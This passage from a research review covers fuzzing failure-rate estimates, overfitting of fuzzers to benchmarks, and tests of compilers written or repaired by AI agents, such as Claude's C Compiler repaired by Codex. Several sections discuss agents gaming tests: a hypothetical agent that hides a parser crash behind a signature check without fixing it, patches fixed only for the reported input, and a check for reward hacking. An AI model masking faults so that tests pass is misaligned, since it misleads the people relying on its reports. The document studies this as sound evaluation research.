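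Good-Turing often gives a looser limit on the failure rate than the rule of three, though. If the 124.8 million inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have put the rate below 0.024 per million, about 30 times lower than the Good-Turing figure. The rule of three gives the lower number whenever there are more than three singletons. Good-Turing is more useful for deciding whether to continue, since it shows how much new behaviour the fuzzer is still finding. When the Good-Turing figure approaches zero, the fuzzer is close to saturation, but any faults it cannot reach remain.

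Lee and Böhme (2025) later found, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, that the estimate can also be far too high when a tool records individual blocks of code instead of whole paths, as is usual. One input that enters a new part of the program may then add hundreds of singletons at once. In their made-up example, the hundredth input raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability of something new is 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Their correction counts the inputs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3 out of 100.

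The correction was tested on eight real programs with coverage guidance switched off. After 24 hours on FreeType, a font library, one run had 425 singleton blocks, but only 59 inputs contained any. In the next equally long stretch of fuzzing, 58 inputs reached new code. Across the programs, the corrected estimator's median error was about a fifth of the original's. For four programs with known bugs, both estimators put the chance of finding a new bug much too high, the original by a factor of about 120 to 3,600 and the corrected one by a factor of about 40 to 350. Such overestimates waste computing time, but they don't make a program look safer than it is.

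### Why coverage guidance biases the estimates

Coverage guidance can cause the opposite error, because every input that the fuzzer adds to its pool changes the distribution of later inputs. In the libFuzzer example, three random bytes had a one-in-16.8-million chance of spelling "HI!". Once the pool contains "HI" followed by some other byte, a mutator that replaces one of the three bytes at random has a one-in-768 chance of producing the crash. Thousands of clean inputs from before that point are little evidence about the failure rate after it.

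Böhme recognised the problem in 2018, but argued that the bias would shrink as discoveries became rarer. His experiments with AFL on six programs seemed to support this. He revised that view in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), which found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in coverage-guided runs. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk reached an acceptable level might need a run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level.

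They proposed two classes of replacement, and Lee and Böhme later tested a version of each. The Reset estimator ignores singletons from before the most recent additions to the pool. On average its estimate was too low by a factor of about 2,600, which could badly mislead someone deciding whether code is safe to release. The Mean Local estimator makes an estimate for each input in the pool and weights it by how often the fuzzer picks that input. It was too high by a factor of about 70, or about 33 with the correction for singletons that appear together. Part of the excess arises because the method has to assume a high chance of discovery for newly added inputs that the fuzzer has not yet altered.

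Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues write that the bias from coverage feedback also prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer could ever reach. Because the true maximum is unknown for real programs, *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking the estimators on synthetic programs built with a known maximum.

Coverage guidance also makes inputs depend on one another. One input can become the parent of many later ones, so a chance event early in the run affects every input descended from it. By contrast, a mutator that picks a random seed from a fixed corpus and alters it at random each time produces independent inputs, even though they cluster around the seeds. In an extreme case, 200,000 inputs might consist of 100 independent families, with all the members of a family passing or failing together. The tester would then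 have 100 independent trials, and the limit would be 3% instead of 0.0015%. Real families are less uniform, so the right figure lies between the two, and there is no simple way to calculate it.

A tester can avoid both problems by using coverage guidance to search for failures and a separate run to measure the rate. After the search, the tester must freeze the program, stop the fuzzer from adding to its pool of inputs, and switch off any mutations that follow a fixed order. Lee and Böhme made the last two changes to AFL++, a successor of AFL, for their unguided experiments. Every new input is then an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, so 200,000 inputs without a failure again support an upper limit of 0.0015% on the failure rate, though only for the kinds of input that random changes to that pool tend to produce.

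## What did comparisons between fuzzers reveal about overfitting?

Developers usually tune a fuzzer by running it on a set of test programs, called a benchmark, and keeping the changes that raise its score. This tuning partly determines which inputs the fuzzer tends to produce. If the programs stay the same for years, the fuzzer may get better at testing those programs without getting better at testing others. Researchers have studied this problem for much longer than the reverse, in which an agent tunes its code to one fuzzer.

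### LAVA-M and its planted bugs

To score fuzzers by the bugs they find, researchers need programs whose bugs they already know. The LAVA tool plants such bugs automatically, and in 2016 its creators used it to build LAVA-M, a benchmark of four small Unix utilities. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reports a few dozen planted bugs in each of three utilities and more than 2,000 in the fourth. Triggering a planted bug produces a sign that identifies it, so researchers can easily count the ones a fuzzer finds.

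Each planted bug triggers only if the input contains a magic value, which is a particular 32-bit number. For example, a program might crash only if four bytes of its input spell "lava". Random bytes almost never do, and coverage guidance helps little because the program compares all four bytes at once. Unlike in the "HI!" example, a partly correct input takes the same branch as an entirely wrong one.

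Fuzzer developers found ways around this. Steelix records partial progress towards satisfying a comparison, so it can work out the value piece by piece. Redqueen watches the values the program compares, looks for one of them in the input, and replaces it with the other. If the program compares "abcd" from the input with "lava", Redqueen writes "lava" where "abcd" stood, and the next run crashes. Paaßen and Davi (2026) report in *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* that fuzzers like Redqueen detect all of LAVA-M's planted bugs. Klees and colleagues had already noted that relatively simple techniques could do so.

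A perfect score on LAVA-M shows that a fuzzer can get past checks for specific values. It was a mistake to treat the score as a measure of general ability, because it is only weak evidence that the fuzzer can find real bugs, which may depend instead on an unusual length or a particular sequence of operations. Tracing comparisons is still useful, since many file formats begin with a fixed signature, and current fuzzers for Rust programs do it too.

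The benchmark could also lead researchers to credit the wrong technique. Wolff and colleagues quote a critique by Zeller and others of a fuzzer whose designers attributed its success to gradient descent, which searches for an input through small improving steps. The fuzzer also extracted magic values from the program, and Zeller and his co-authors concluded that this explained its very strong LAVA-M result and that gradient descent had contributed little.

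LAVA-M nevertheless stayed in use for years. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that LAVA-M was the most used benchmark, appearing in 17% of them. They add that researchers now consider it flawed, and that more recent papers often included it only to compare their results with older ones.

### Rankings that depend on the programs and seeds

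Testing on real programs avoids the problem of a single planted fault type, but the choice of programs can still determine which fuzzer performs best. Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. The median paper used seven real programs, and papers usually didn't explain why they chose the ones they did. Klees and colleagues also retested AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, on three programs from its original evaluation, and it again generally found more crashes than AFL. On two image-processing programs that other papers had used, they found no statistically significant difference between the two fuzzers. The choice of seed mattered as much. On one program, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs from an empty seed and 24 from a small non-empty one.

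None of this proves that anyone tuned AFLFast to its test programs. Klees and colleagues worried that once the field settled on a standard benchmark, developers might adopt tricks that helped mainly on the benchmark's programs. To guard against this overfitting, they suggested using a fixed set of programs plus another set that changes often, perhaps through a recurring competition. One such competition, Rode0day, already existed, but it planted its bugs automatically, and they warned that a fuzzer could overfit to the planting method even if the programs were new.

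Wolff and colleagues later measured how much a ranking depends on the benchmark. They ran AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Entropic (a variant of libFuzzer) on 11 programs, with 24 one-day trials of each fuzzer on each program (1,056 in all), and ranked the fuzzers by code coverage. The seeds for each trial were a random sample from the large collections that OSS-Fuzz had built up over many years. The sample changed from trial to trial but was the same for all four fuzzers.

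Program size had the largest effect on how the fuzzers ranked. From the smallest of the 11 programs to the largest, AFL++ rose by about one place out of four and libFuzzer fell by about one. libFuzzer also ranked lower when the seeds already covered more of the program, whereas AFL ranked higher. Entropic's rank hardly changed with any of these properties. The seed effects were fairly small on average, but they varied from program to program. When the seeds covered more code, AFL++ did better relative to Entropic in an image library and worse in a network-capture library.

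A benchmark of small programs with few seeds would therefore overstate libFuzzer's performance even if its developers had never seen the benchmark. The benchmark would be a biased sample, and the result would be overfitting only if the developers used the scores to choose their changes.

### Fixed seeds in FuzzBench

Developers did use scores this way on FuzzBench, a free platform that Google released in 2020 for comparing fuzzers. A typical FuzzBench experiment tests each fuzzer on about 20 open-source programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours on each program. In *Green Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Ounjai, Wüstholz and Christakis (2023) counted more than 150 public experiments involving AFL++, many of which compared several variants of it. FuzzBench always starts a given program from the same seeds, so each experiment showed developers again how their fuzzer performed from those seeds.

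Ounjai and colleagues ran six fuzzers on 20 programs, once with FuzzBench's fixed seeds and once with a randomly chosen seed for each run. The table gives each fuzzer's average rank by coverage, where lower is better:

| Fuzzer | Fixed seeds | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| Entropic | 3.10 | 2.33 |
| Eclipser | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| Honggfuzz | 3.43 | 3.20 |
| AFL | 4.20 | 4.30 |
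| libFuzzer | 4.83 | 4.93 |

AFL++ lost first place to Entropic, and Ounjai and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the fixed seeds. That is plausible, but the table is modest evidence for it. AFL++ slipped by only 0.2 and lost the lead mainly because Entropic improved by almost 0.8. Eclipser slipped three times as much as AFL++, and Ounjai and colleagues do not report a similar history of tuning for it. AFL++ may have lost ground partly because it had already explored the random seeds it started from, which came from a collection it had generated. In Wolff and colleagues' one-program experiment, seeds generated by AFL hurt AFL and AFL++ more than they hurt libFuzzer and Entropic.

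Varying the seeds is worthwhile whichever explanation is right, and it need not take much computing time. GreenBench, the platform that Ounjai and colleagues built, replaces 20 long runs per program with 100 runs of 15 minutes, each from a different seed. Its ranking of fuzzers correlated at 0.83 with the ranking from full-length runs with random seeds, and it used about a twentieth of the computing time of a standard FuzzBench experiment.

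### Hidden programs

Machine-learning researchers usually train a model on one set of data and evaluate it on another. Ounjai and colleagues propose that fuzzer developers do the same with programs, and Schloegel and colleagues list a similar recommendation that Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman made in 2022. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Liu, Metzman and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition at the Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop (SBFT) that used this approach. Entrants could test their fuzzers on 29 public programs. The organisers then ran the eight entries and four established fuzzers on those programs and on 24 hidden ones. They used FuzzBench, which keeps fuzzers and test programs separate, so developers didn't have to adapt their fuzzers to the hidden programs.

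The entries AFLrustrust and PASTIS did best at finding bugs, and Google (2023) reports that they split a prize of $11,337. The competition used 15 programs with one bug each, and each of these two fuzzers typically found 8 of the bugs. Only five of the programs were public, so at least three of the eight bugs were in programs that the entrants had not seen. The fuzzers' effectiveness was therefore evidently not limited to the public programs.

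AFL++ had the best coverage of the established fuzzers and beat most of the entries on most programs. This is weak evidence that its FuzzBench record did not come from overfitting, since 24 of the 38 programs used to measure coverage were public. Liu and colleagues published only combined scores, which don't show how much worse any fuzzer did on the hidden programs. They also found that the original AFL found more bugs than AFL++ but covered less code. Developers who tune a fuzzer for coverage may therefore raise its score without making it better at finding bugs.

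Later competitions changed the scoring. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (2024) scored five fuzzers by how many artificial faults they detected. *SBFT'25 Competition Report* (2025) explains that two fuzzers can cover equal amounts of code with almost no overlap, so that year's contest rewarded fuzzers for reliably reaching code that others missed. The entry rules in SBFT's *Fuzzing Competition* also required general-purpose fuzzers and banned code that "unfairly accesses information about benchmarks", even though hidden programs make this kind of cheating harder.

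### Many artificial faults

The 2024 competition took its method from mutation analysis, which makes many small changes to a program and counts how many of the resulting faults a test detects. A change might replace "less than" with "at least", or add 16 to a length limit. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) applied 31 types of change to seven programs, producing 141,278 altered versions. Evaluating one fuzzer on all of them took about four years of processor time, even with faults grouped so that one run could test several.

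AFL++, the best of the four fuzzers, detected 8.8% of the faults. It ran the altered code for only 30.9% of the faults and detected 28.3% of those. A sanitizer for memory errors raised the 28.3% to 34.2%. Some changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so no fuzzer could detect them all. But Görz and colleagues inspected a sample of the undetected faults and found that most did affect behaviour, while few could have caused a crash, so a better oracle would have helped more there than more inputs.

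They argue that tests cannot overfit to so many varied and randomly placed faults. This is convincing against the worry that developers will tune a fuzzer to a short list of known bugs. It is less convincing for the fault types, since anyone can read the list of 31, and LAVA-M also had thousands of bugs. But LAVA-M's bugs were all of one type, so one trick found them all. No comparable trick is known for the 31 types together, though a fuzzer could still be tuned to the seven programs.

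They also argue that a benchmark made from bugs found in released software can be biased against a fuzzer that the developers already used. If developers fuzzed a program with AFL before release and fixed the bugs it found, the remaining bugs are ones that AFL tends to miss. AFL will then score badly on that program, and a different fuzzer will look better than it would have on the original code.

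### How much of a ranking is chance

A fuzzer that does well on public programs and badly on hidden ones may have overfitted, or the hidden programs may happen not to suit it. Madadi, Lee and colleagues, in *In Bugs We Trust?*, published in July 2026, measured how often rankings disagree for reasons like this. They used split-half reliability, a method that psychologists use to check questionnaires. It works as follows:

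1. Divide the benchmark's programs at random into two equal halves.
2. Rank the same fuzzers separately on each half.
3. Calculate the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.
4. Repeat with many other random divisions, and average the results.

Madadi and colleagues ranked nine fuzzers on 16 FuzzBench test programs. The average correlation between the rankings on two halves of the programs was 0.84 when they ranked by coverage, but only 0.37 when they ranked by bugs found. The fuzzer that found the most bugs on one half often came fourth to sixth on the other. On Magma, a benchmark of 138 real bugs reinserted into newer versions of nine programs, the correlations were 0.78 for coverage and 0.60 for bugs. Between single FuzzBench programs, the correlation for bugs was 0.07, so the fuzzer that found the most bugs on one program was close to a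 random pick for another.

Coverage on one half of FuzzBench even predicted how fuzzers ranked by bugs found on the other half (correlation 0.63) better than bugs found on the first half did. Bugs are rare, so a few lucky finds can reorder that ranking. The SBFT competition had ten hidden programs with one bug each, probably too few bugs to distinguish overfitting from luck.

Fuzzers can still be overfitted to a whole benchmark when the split-half figure is high. If someone divided LAVA-M's planted bugs in two, fuzzers that solve magic values would lead on both halves. The method measures whether a result would hold on more programs of the same kind, and testing whether it would hold more widely requires other kinds of program.

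Coverage scores can also contain errors. *The Things That Count*, a February 2026 study plan by Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, traces several in FuzzBench. For example, fuzzers derived from AFL++ store record-keeping files in the same folder as their test inputs. FuzzBench runs the test program on every file in that folder, so it may credit a fuzzer with coverage from files it never used as inputs. Holl and colleagues propose experiments to test whether such errors affected past rankings.

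In a study from October 2026, Paaßen and Davi compared three fuzzers on 20 Rust programs, running each fuzzer on each program 30 times for a day. They recorded when each fuzzer reached "unsafe" code, where the compiler no longer guarantees memory safety, instead of using detectors for known bugs, which can give a fuzzer clues about where the bugs are. They still recommend replacing some of the test programs from one evaluation to the next. No fuzzer did best on every program. The AFL-based one was clearly fastest on a text-search library but did worse than both others on a graphics library. Results like these are a reason to run more than one fuzzer on a new program, since there is no dependable way to pick the best one in advance.

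### What carries over to agent-written code

Fixed targets cause almost the same problems for agents. A fuzzer's developers repeatedly see their scores on the same programs and seeds, and an agent sees findings from the same fuzzer, harness and seeds. GreenBench's remedy can also be used with agents, because a developer can easily start each fuzzing run from different seeds.

The problem of narrow fault types also applies to agent-written code. LAVA-M rewarded fuzzers for finding one kind of bug, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes rewards an agent for removing one kind of failure. Görz and colleagues' results suggest that such a fuzzer would miss many of the other faults.

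Shared seeds can distort a comparison in both settings. If the development fuzzer and the held-out fuzzer start from the same corpus, both will search near the same examples, and the held-out fuzzer may miss faults it would have found from its own seeds.

But a fuzzer's developers try to raise the failure rate f(c, D) by changing the input distribution D while the programs c stay fixed. An agent changes c while D stays fixed, and it succeeds when the fuzzer finds fewer failures. The shifts in rank in the fuzzer studies therefore cannot be used to estimate the size of the transfer gap in an agent's code.

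Unlike a fuzzer's author, who can't change the programs in FuzzBench, the agent can also edit the program under test. It can delete a feature that keeps crashing, which may be a good repair if nobody needs the feature. It can also make the fault harder to reach. Suppose the agent responds to a crash in the record parser by requiring every record to begin with a new four-byte signature, but doesn't fix the faulty copying code. The parser now rejects the old seeds because they lack the signature, and random changes will almost never supply it. The development fuzzer would probably find no crashes overnight. LAVA automatically puts faults behind similar checks, and a fuzzer such as Redqueen, which reads the expected value from the comparison, could still reach this one.

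## What happens when a compiler hardened against one fuzzer meets another?

Compilers provide the most direct evidence on whether code repaired against one fuzzer also does well when tested with a second. Developers of GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source C compilers, have been fixing bugs found by Csmith since before 2011, and other researchers have since tested the same compilers with different generators. An AI agent repaired Claude's C Compiler using only one generator's findings, and a researcher then tested the repaired compiler with a second generator.

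### How Csmith and YARPGen generate C programs

Both tools look for miscompilations, in which a compiler accepts a valid program and silently produces code that computes the wrong result. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from a version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux. It compiled a five-line function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255 into code that returned true.

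To expose such errors, a test program must have only one correct result. Its output therefore can't depend on undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, or on unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between alternatives, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. The 1999 C standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour.

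Csmith first creates random data structures and then writes the program from the top down, starting with a single function. At each point it picks a construct, such as an assignment, a loop or a function call, at random from a table of probabilities. It rejects choices that the language doesn't allow there. If the construct needs a variable or a function, Csmith picks an existing one or creates a new one. It then updates its record of where each pointer may point, runs a set of safety checks, and discards the new fragment if they fail. Csmith adds runtime checks to arithmetic that might go wrong. For instance, it replaces the division x / y with a wrapper that returns x if y is zero and x / y otherwise.

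The finished program takes no input. It combines the final values of its global variables into a checksum and prints it. The tester compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation levels, and compares the checksums. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which one is wrong.

*Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a fuzzer designed to test arithmetic without these wrappers. YARPGen calculates the value of every variable as it generates the program, so it can find undefined operations and replace them with safe ones. If a + b would overflow, YARPGen writes a − b instead, and it replaces a division by zero with a multiplication. It puts the starting values in a separate file from the code that uses them so that the compiler can't calculate the results in advance and delete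 most of the program.

The same calculation lets YARPGen predict the correct checksum, but Livinskii and colleagues compared compilers with each other instead, because a stored checksum makes it hard to shrink a failing program automatically. Comparison misses any fault that all the compilers share, but the team found that independent compilers very rarely make the same mistake.

YARPGen also randomises 23 of its own settings for each program. In one program, 85% of variables might have the one-byte type char, and in the next only 3%. Its generation policies produce clusters of similar operations or constants near the limits of a type, because optimisers contain special code for such patterns. To test these policies, Livinskii and colleagues took nine bugs that crash LLVM and ran YARPGen for 72 hours with the policies on and 72 hours with them off. Four of the bugs never appeared with the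 policies off, although two of those four appeared only once with them on. Another bug appeared almost five times as often with the policies off. Even within one generator, the settings strongly affect which bugs a tester is likely to find.

The two generators cover different parts of C, but they also have gaps in common:

| Feature of the test programs | Csmith, as described in 2011 | YARPGen version 1 |
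|---|---|---|
| Calls between generated functions | Yes | No |
| Loops | Yes | Experimental only |
| Signed arithmetic without safety wrappers | Rarely | Yes |
| Floating-point numbers | No | Experimental only |
| Strings and dynamically allocated memory | No | No |
| Recursion | No | No |
| Invalid programs that a compiler should reject | No | No |

### What other generators found in GCC and LLVM

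By 2011 Csmith had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler Yang and colleagues tested crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others. Even CompCert, which has a formal proof of correctness, produced wrong code because of bugs in parts the proof did not cover.

Developers fixed most of the bugs reported in GCC and LLVM, and Csmith found fewer and fewer new ones. According to *CSMITHEDGE*, by Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, Regehr wrote in July 2019 that he had run a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight without a crash or a miscompilation. By the rule of three, that puts LLVM's failure rate on Csmith's programs below about three in a million.

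Yet LLVM still had plenty of bugs. Even-Mendoza and colleagues loosened some of Csmith's restrictions, removed wrappers that turned out to be unnecessary, and used separate tools to filter out programs with undefined behaviour. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2023), in *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, rewrote most of YARPGen so that it could generate complex loops. The system in *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) went through 1,760 old bug reports and extracted 587 ways of altering a program. *GapForge* (2026) has a language model write programs aimed at parts of the compiler that earlier tests did not reach. All of them reported new bugs:

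| Tool | GCC | LLVM | Other compilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YARPGen version 1 | 83 | 62 | 76 |
| Csmith with looser restrictions | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| YARPGen version 2 | 66 | 28 | 28 |
| Alterations taken from bug reports | 28 | 37 | – |
| *GapForge* | 5 | 7 | – |

These counts show that a compiler can pass a very large number of tests from one generator and still fail tests from another. They can't be used to rank the tools, because the campaigns differed in length and tested different versions of the compilers, and some of the counts include crashes as well as miscompilations.

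Livinskii and colleagues attribute this saturation to biases in the generator that prevent it from exercising some parts of the compiler. For example, LLVM has a rule that rewrites x − 1 − y into a more efficient equivalent, but only if the two subtractions are adjacent. A safety check from Csmith's wrappers can separate them and hide the pattern, so a bug in such a rule may go undetected no matter how many Csmith programs are run.

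The experiment by Even-Mendoza and colleagues supports this explanation particularly well because they started from Csmith. Their loosened version found seven miscompilations in compilers where intensive testing with the ordinary version found none. Their tool also varied which language features each program used, so the looser restrictions may not explain the whole difference.

Code coverage would not have revealed the problem. LLVM's own unit tests already covered 78.87% of its code regions, and adding YARPGen's programs raised that only to 79.04%, even though YARPGen found 62 bugs in LLVM. Most of those bugs were presumably in code that the unit tests had run without triggering them.

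In *A New Compiler Fuzzing Paper*, Regehr discusses an earlier rival that also did without Csmith's wrappers and found what he calls simple math errors in both GCC and LLVM. He expects almost any new C generator to find bugs that Csmith cannot. Writing a generator involves a hundred small choices, such as how long to make functions and where to put parentheses, and nobody knows beforehand which matter. He concedes that comparing the two tools on these compilers was not entirely fair, since developers had already spent years fixing the bugs Csmith found.

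A second testing method does not always find many more bugs. In a comment on Regehr's post, one tester says his team tested file systems for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory with random inputs, then switched to model checking, which explores a program's possible states systematically. He had expected to find many more bugs, but few new ones appeared. He points out that these file systems had about 10,000 lines of code and far fewer hard-to-reach parts than a C compiler.

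None of this proves that GCC and LLVM overfitted to Csmith, because there are no measurements of their failure rates under another generator before and after the Csmith repairs. It seems more likely that most of the repairs helped with all kinds of programs, and that the bugs found later already existed before those repairs.

Individual repairs provide more direct evidence of overfitting. In their two-year campaign, Livinskii and colleagues found 11 bugs, five in LLVM and six in GCC, that developers had only partly fixed. The program in the bug report compiled correctly after the repair, but other programs still triggered the same fault. Experienced developers of mature compilers made these partial fixes, so an agent that fixes a compiler one failing program at a time could easily do the same.

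### Claude's C Compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how he used 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write Anthropic's compiler in Rust. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents tested their work on existing test suites and open-source programs.

To find compiler bugs that appeared only when compiling the Linux kernel, Carlini used GCC to compile a random selection of the kernel's files and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler had a bug that affected at least one of its files. This gave the agents a good oracle but not a fuzzer, because every test used the same kernel source code.

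The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code. It could build a working Linux kernel and passed about 99% of the tests in most suites. Carlini warned that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem.

Even so, the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, according to the GitHub report that prompted Regehr's test. Yang and colleagues had argued 15 years earlier that fixed test suites were inadequate for compilers because they contain too few unusual combinations of language features. The compiler's high pass rates and frequent miscompilations are consistent with that argument.

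Regehr (2026) then connected YARPGen version 1 to the compiler and dealt with the failures one at a time:

1. He ran YARPGen until the compiler miscompiled a program.
2. He used C-Vise, a tool that repeatedly deletes parts of a program and keeps the result if it still fails, to cut the program down to a few lines.
3. He gave the short program to OpenAI's Codex, which also had GCC and LLVM for reference, and asked it to fix the bug and add a regression test.
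4. He ran YARPGen again.

After 11 repairs, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no miscompilations, and neither did an equally long run of Csmith, the held-out fuzzer.

If the repairs had helped only with YARPGen's programs, Csmith's failure rate would have stayed at 14% and the Csmith run would have produced about 28,000 miscompilations. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 200. The clean result also can't be explained by Csmith's programs being easier for this compiler, since before the repairs they broke it more often than YARPGen's did.

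The "before" figures are less reliable than the "after" ones because they come from small samples that someone else generated, possibly with different settings. But a negligible failure rate would be very unlikely to produce 14 failures in a sample of 101, and the settings would have to differ enormously to explain a fall from 14% to less than 0.0015%. The fall is therefore strong evidence that, in this case, the repairs did not overfit to YARPGen.

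The original compiler had not overfitted irreparably to its test suites either. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the design would be so specialised to those tests that it could never compile C in general. Eleven repairs removed the failures that both generators had been finding, so the faults seem to have been local mistakes.

Regehr does not explain how these 11 repairs relate to the 34 miscompilation bugs that he counts in his later essay.

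### Why the repairs carried over to Csmith

Codex's summaries of its repairs suggest why they helped with both generators. Ten of the 11 deal with the width of integers or whether they can be negative. Four of those concern narrowing, an optimisation that replaces a 64-bit operation with one on fewer bits. Csmith and YARPGen both generate large amounts of integer arithmetic at different widths, so a compiler that gets the basic rules wrong will fail on programs from either.

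One bug affected conditions that the compiler could evaluate in advance. When C converts a number to a smaller type, it keeps only the lowest bits, so converting 256 to eight bits gives zero, which counts as false in a condition. The compiler treated conversions as if they never changed a value, so it would have used 256, which counts as true, and chosen the wrong branch. Codex's repair corrected this, which helps with any program that contains such a conversion, whether YARPGen, Csmith or a person wrote it.

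Another bug affected division by a constant. The compiler used a fast method that works only for numbers that fit in a signed 32-bit integer, which are at most 2,147,483,647. It wrongly assumed that many unsigned 32-bit numbers fit, although these can be about twice as large. The one reduced program that Regehr prints divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. He doesn't say which of the 11 bugs it triggered, but this repair addresses that kind of division. According to its summary, Codex corrected the faulty assumption about the range of unsigned numbers, whereas an overfitted repair might have made an exception for 3,357,492,005 or for division by 3.

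Repeated fuzzing probably also helped. Two of the four narrowing repairs changed how the same part of the compiler handled left shifts, so neither repair alone had fixed every fault there. If Regehr had only rerun the program that exposed the first fault, he would probably have missed the second. Instead, each new YARPGen run tested the repaired code on thousands of other programs.

Codex wrote the summaries of its own work, and Regehr did not study the code. He writes that he doesn't know whether the repairs are good beyond seeming to work. Some repairs make an optimisation apply less often, which is safe but can slow down the compiled programs, and neither fuzzer measures speed.

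### Limits of the result

Regehr gave Codex unusually good conditions. A raw YARPGen program is usually very large and full of patterns typical of the generator, and an agent might mistake one of them for the cause of a failure. Reducing the program to a few lines removes most of these patterns. Codex could also use GCC and LLVM to find the right answer for any valid program, but most new software has no such reference.

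Human judgement mattered at least once. C-Vise had deleted too much from one program and left it with undefined behaviour, so the compiler had no correct output to match. Codex tried to repair the compiler anyway and went badly wrong. Regehr noticed and discarded the change, but an agent in an unattended loop might have kept it and damaged working code. Livinskii and colleagues say that reduction tends to introduce undefined behaviour, and they guard against it by running several checking tools on the program as it shrinks. Nobody has repeated Regehr's experiment without the reduction, the reference compilers or the human, so how much each contributed is unknown.

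The two fuzzers are also closely related, since both come from Regehr's research group and concentrate on integer computation in valid C programs. Regehr limits his conclusion to the subset of C that the two tools generate, and has no doubt that the compiler contains more bugs outside that subset.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* identifies two places to look for faults. The compiler can do floating-point arithmetic on constants during compilation, which adds complicated code that Csmith and YARPGen version 1 would hardly test. It also lacks proper type checking, a fault that generators of valid programs cannot detect and that helps explain why the compiler accepted so many invalid programs in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

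An overnight run can also miss rare bugs. For an experiment on generation policies, Livinskii and colleagues started with 22 LLVM crashes that YARPGen had already found. They could not trigger 13 of them again in 72 hours on a 32-thread machine. Regehr's test ran 200,000 programs per night, which was enough to show that the common failures were gone, but bugs as rare as those 13 could easily have remained.

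Claude's C Compiler is also a much easier case than GCC or LLVM. Regehr says that most of the bugs random testers find in mature compilers are in the optimisers, where a small change in the program can activate quite different code. This compiler hardly optimises, and he describes the 11 bugs as mistakes that a person might make after reading the C standard carelessly. Two generators are likely to find the same bugs when the mistakes are this basic. Their findings would probably overlap less on a compiler with a large optimiser, as the long series of new bugs in GCC and LLVM suggests.

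The obvious next step is to test the repaired compiler with an unrelated fuzzer. Regehr published his version and invited others to continue, but no results from such a test appear to have been published by October 2026. The loop-focused version of YARPGen would be a modest start, although it comes from the same group. A fuzzer that generates floating-point code or alters real programs would be a better test.

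### Two more compilers written by agents

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) studies the Axon compiler. An agent wrote Axon under human supervision and tested it on a small set of benchmark programs during development. Axon has formal proofs of correctness, but they rely on an unproved description of what each processor instruction does.

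Rinard's system checks that description by generating random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, running each one on both the description and a real processor, and comparing the results. Other tests look for optimisations that Axon's built-in checker rejects. A rejection means that the optimiser or the checker needs fixing, but it does not lead to wrong code because Axon discards the optimisation. An agent repairs each problem and has to show that the repair works on both the batch of tests that exposed the problem and a new batch.

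At first, most of the random inputs triggered a defect or a rejection. After a small number of repairs, new random inputs triggered neither. Rinard also examined the code of each repair. He concludes that developing Axon on a few benchmarks had left isolated faults, and that neither the compiler nor the repairs showed signs of reward hacking.

This is good evidence that the agent did not just memorise failing inputs. It is weaker evidence against overfitting to the generator, because the new inputs came from the same generator as the old ones. For example, the instruction tests take two-thirds of their constants from a fixed pool of special values, such as powers of two and their neighbours. Rinard did not report a test with an unrelated generator, as Regehr did with Csmith.

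*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a C compiler of about 220,000 lines that agents wrote in Rust for $44.38 in model usage. Huang and colleagues tested it on the same 100 Csmith programs throughout, so their results reveal even less about how it would handle new programs. At first 61 programs passed, 29 did not compile, six were miscompiled, and four ran out of time under both the new compiler and Clang. The agents fixed all six miscompilations and 26 of the compilation errors, so 93 programs then passed. The other seven ran out of time under both compilers.

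A later version of the compiler still passed all 93, which Huang and colleagues cite as evidence that later work had not undone the repairs. The test is suitable for that purpose. A new set of programs to check the repairs themselves could have been generated quickly. In experiments by Even-Mendoza and colleagues, Csmith generated about 346 programs an hour on a small virtual machine, so 100 new ones would take about 17 minutes.

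## Do AI-written patches fix the fault or only the crashing input?

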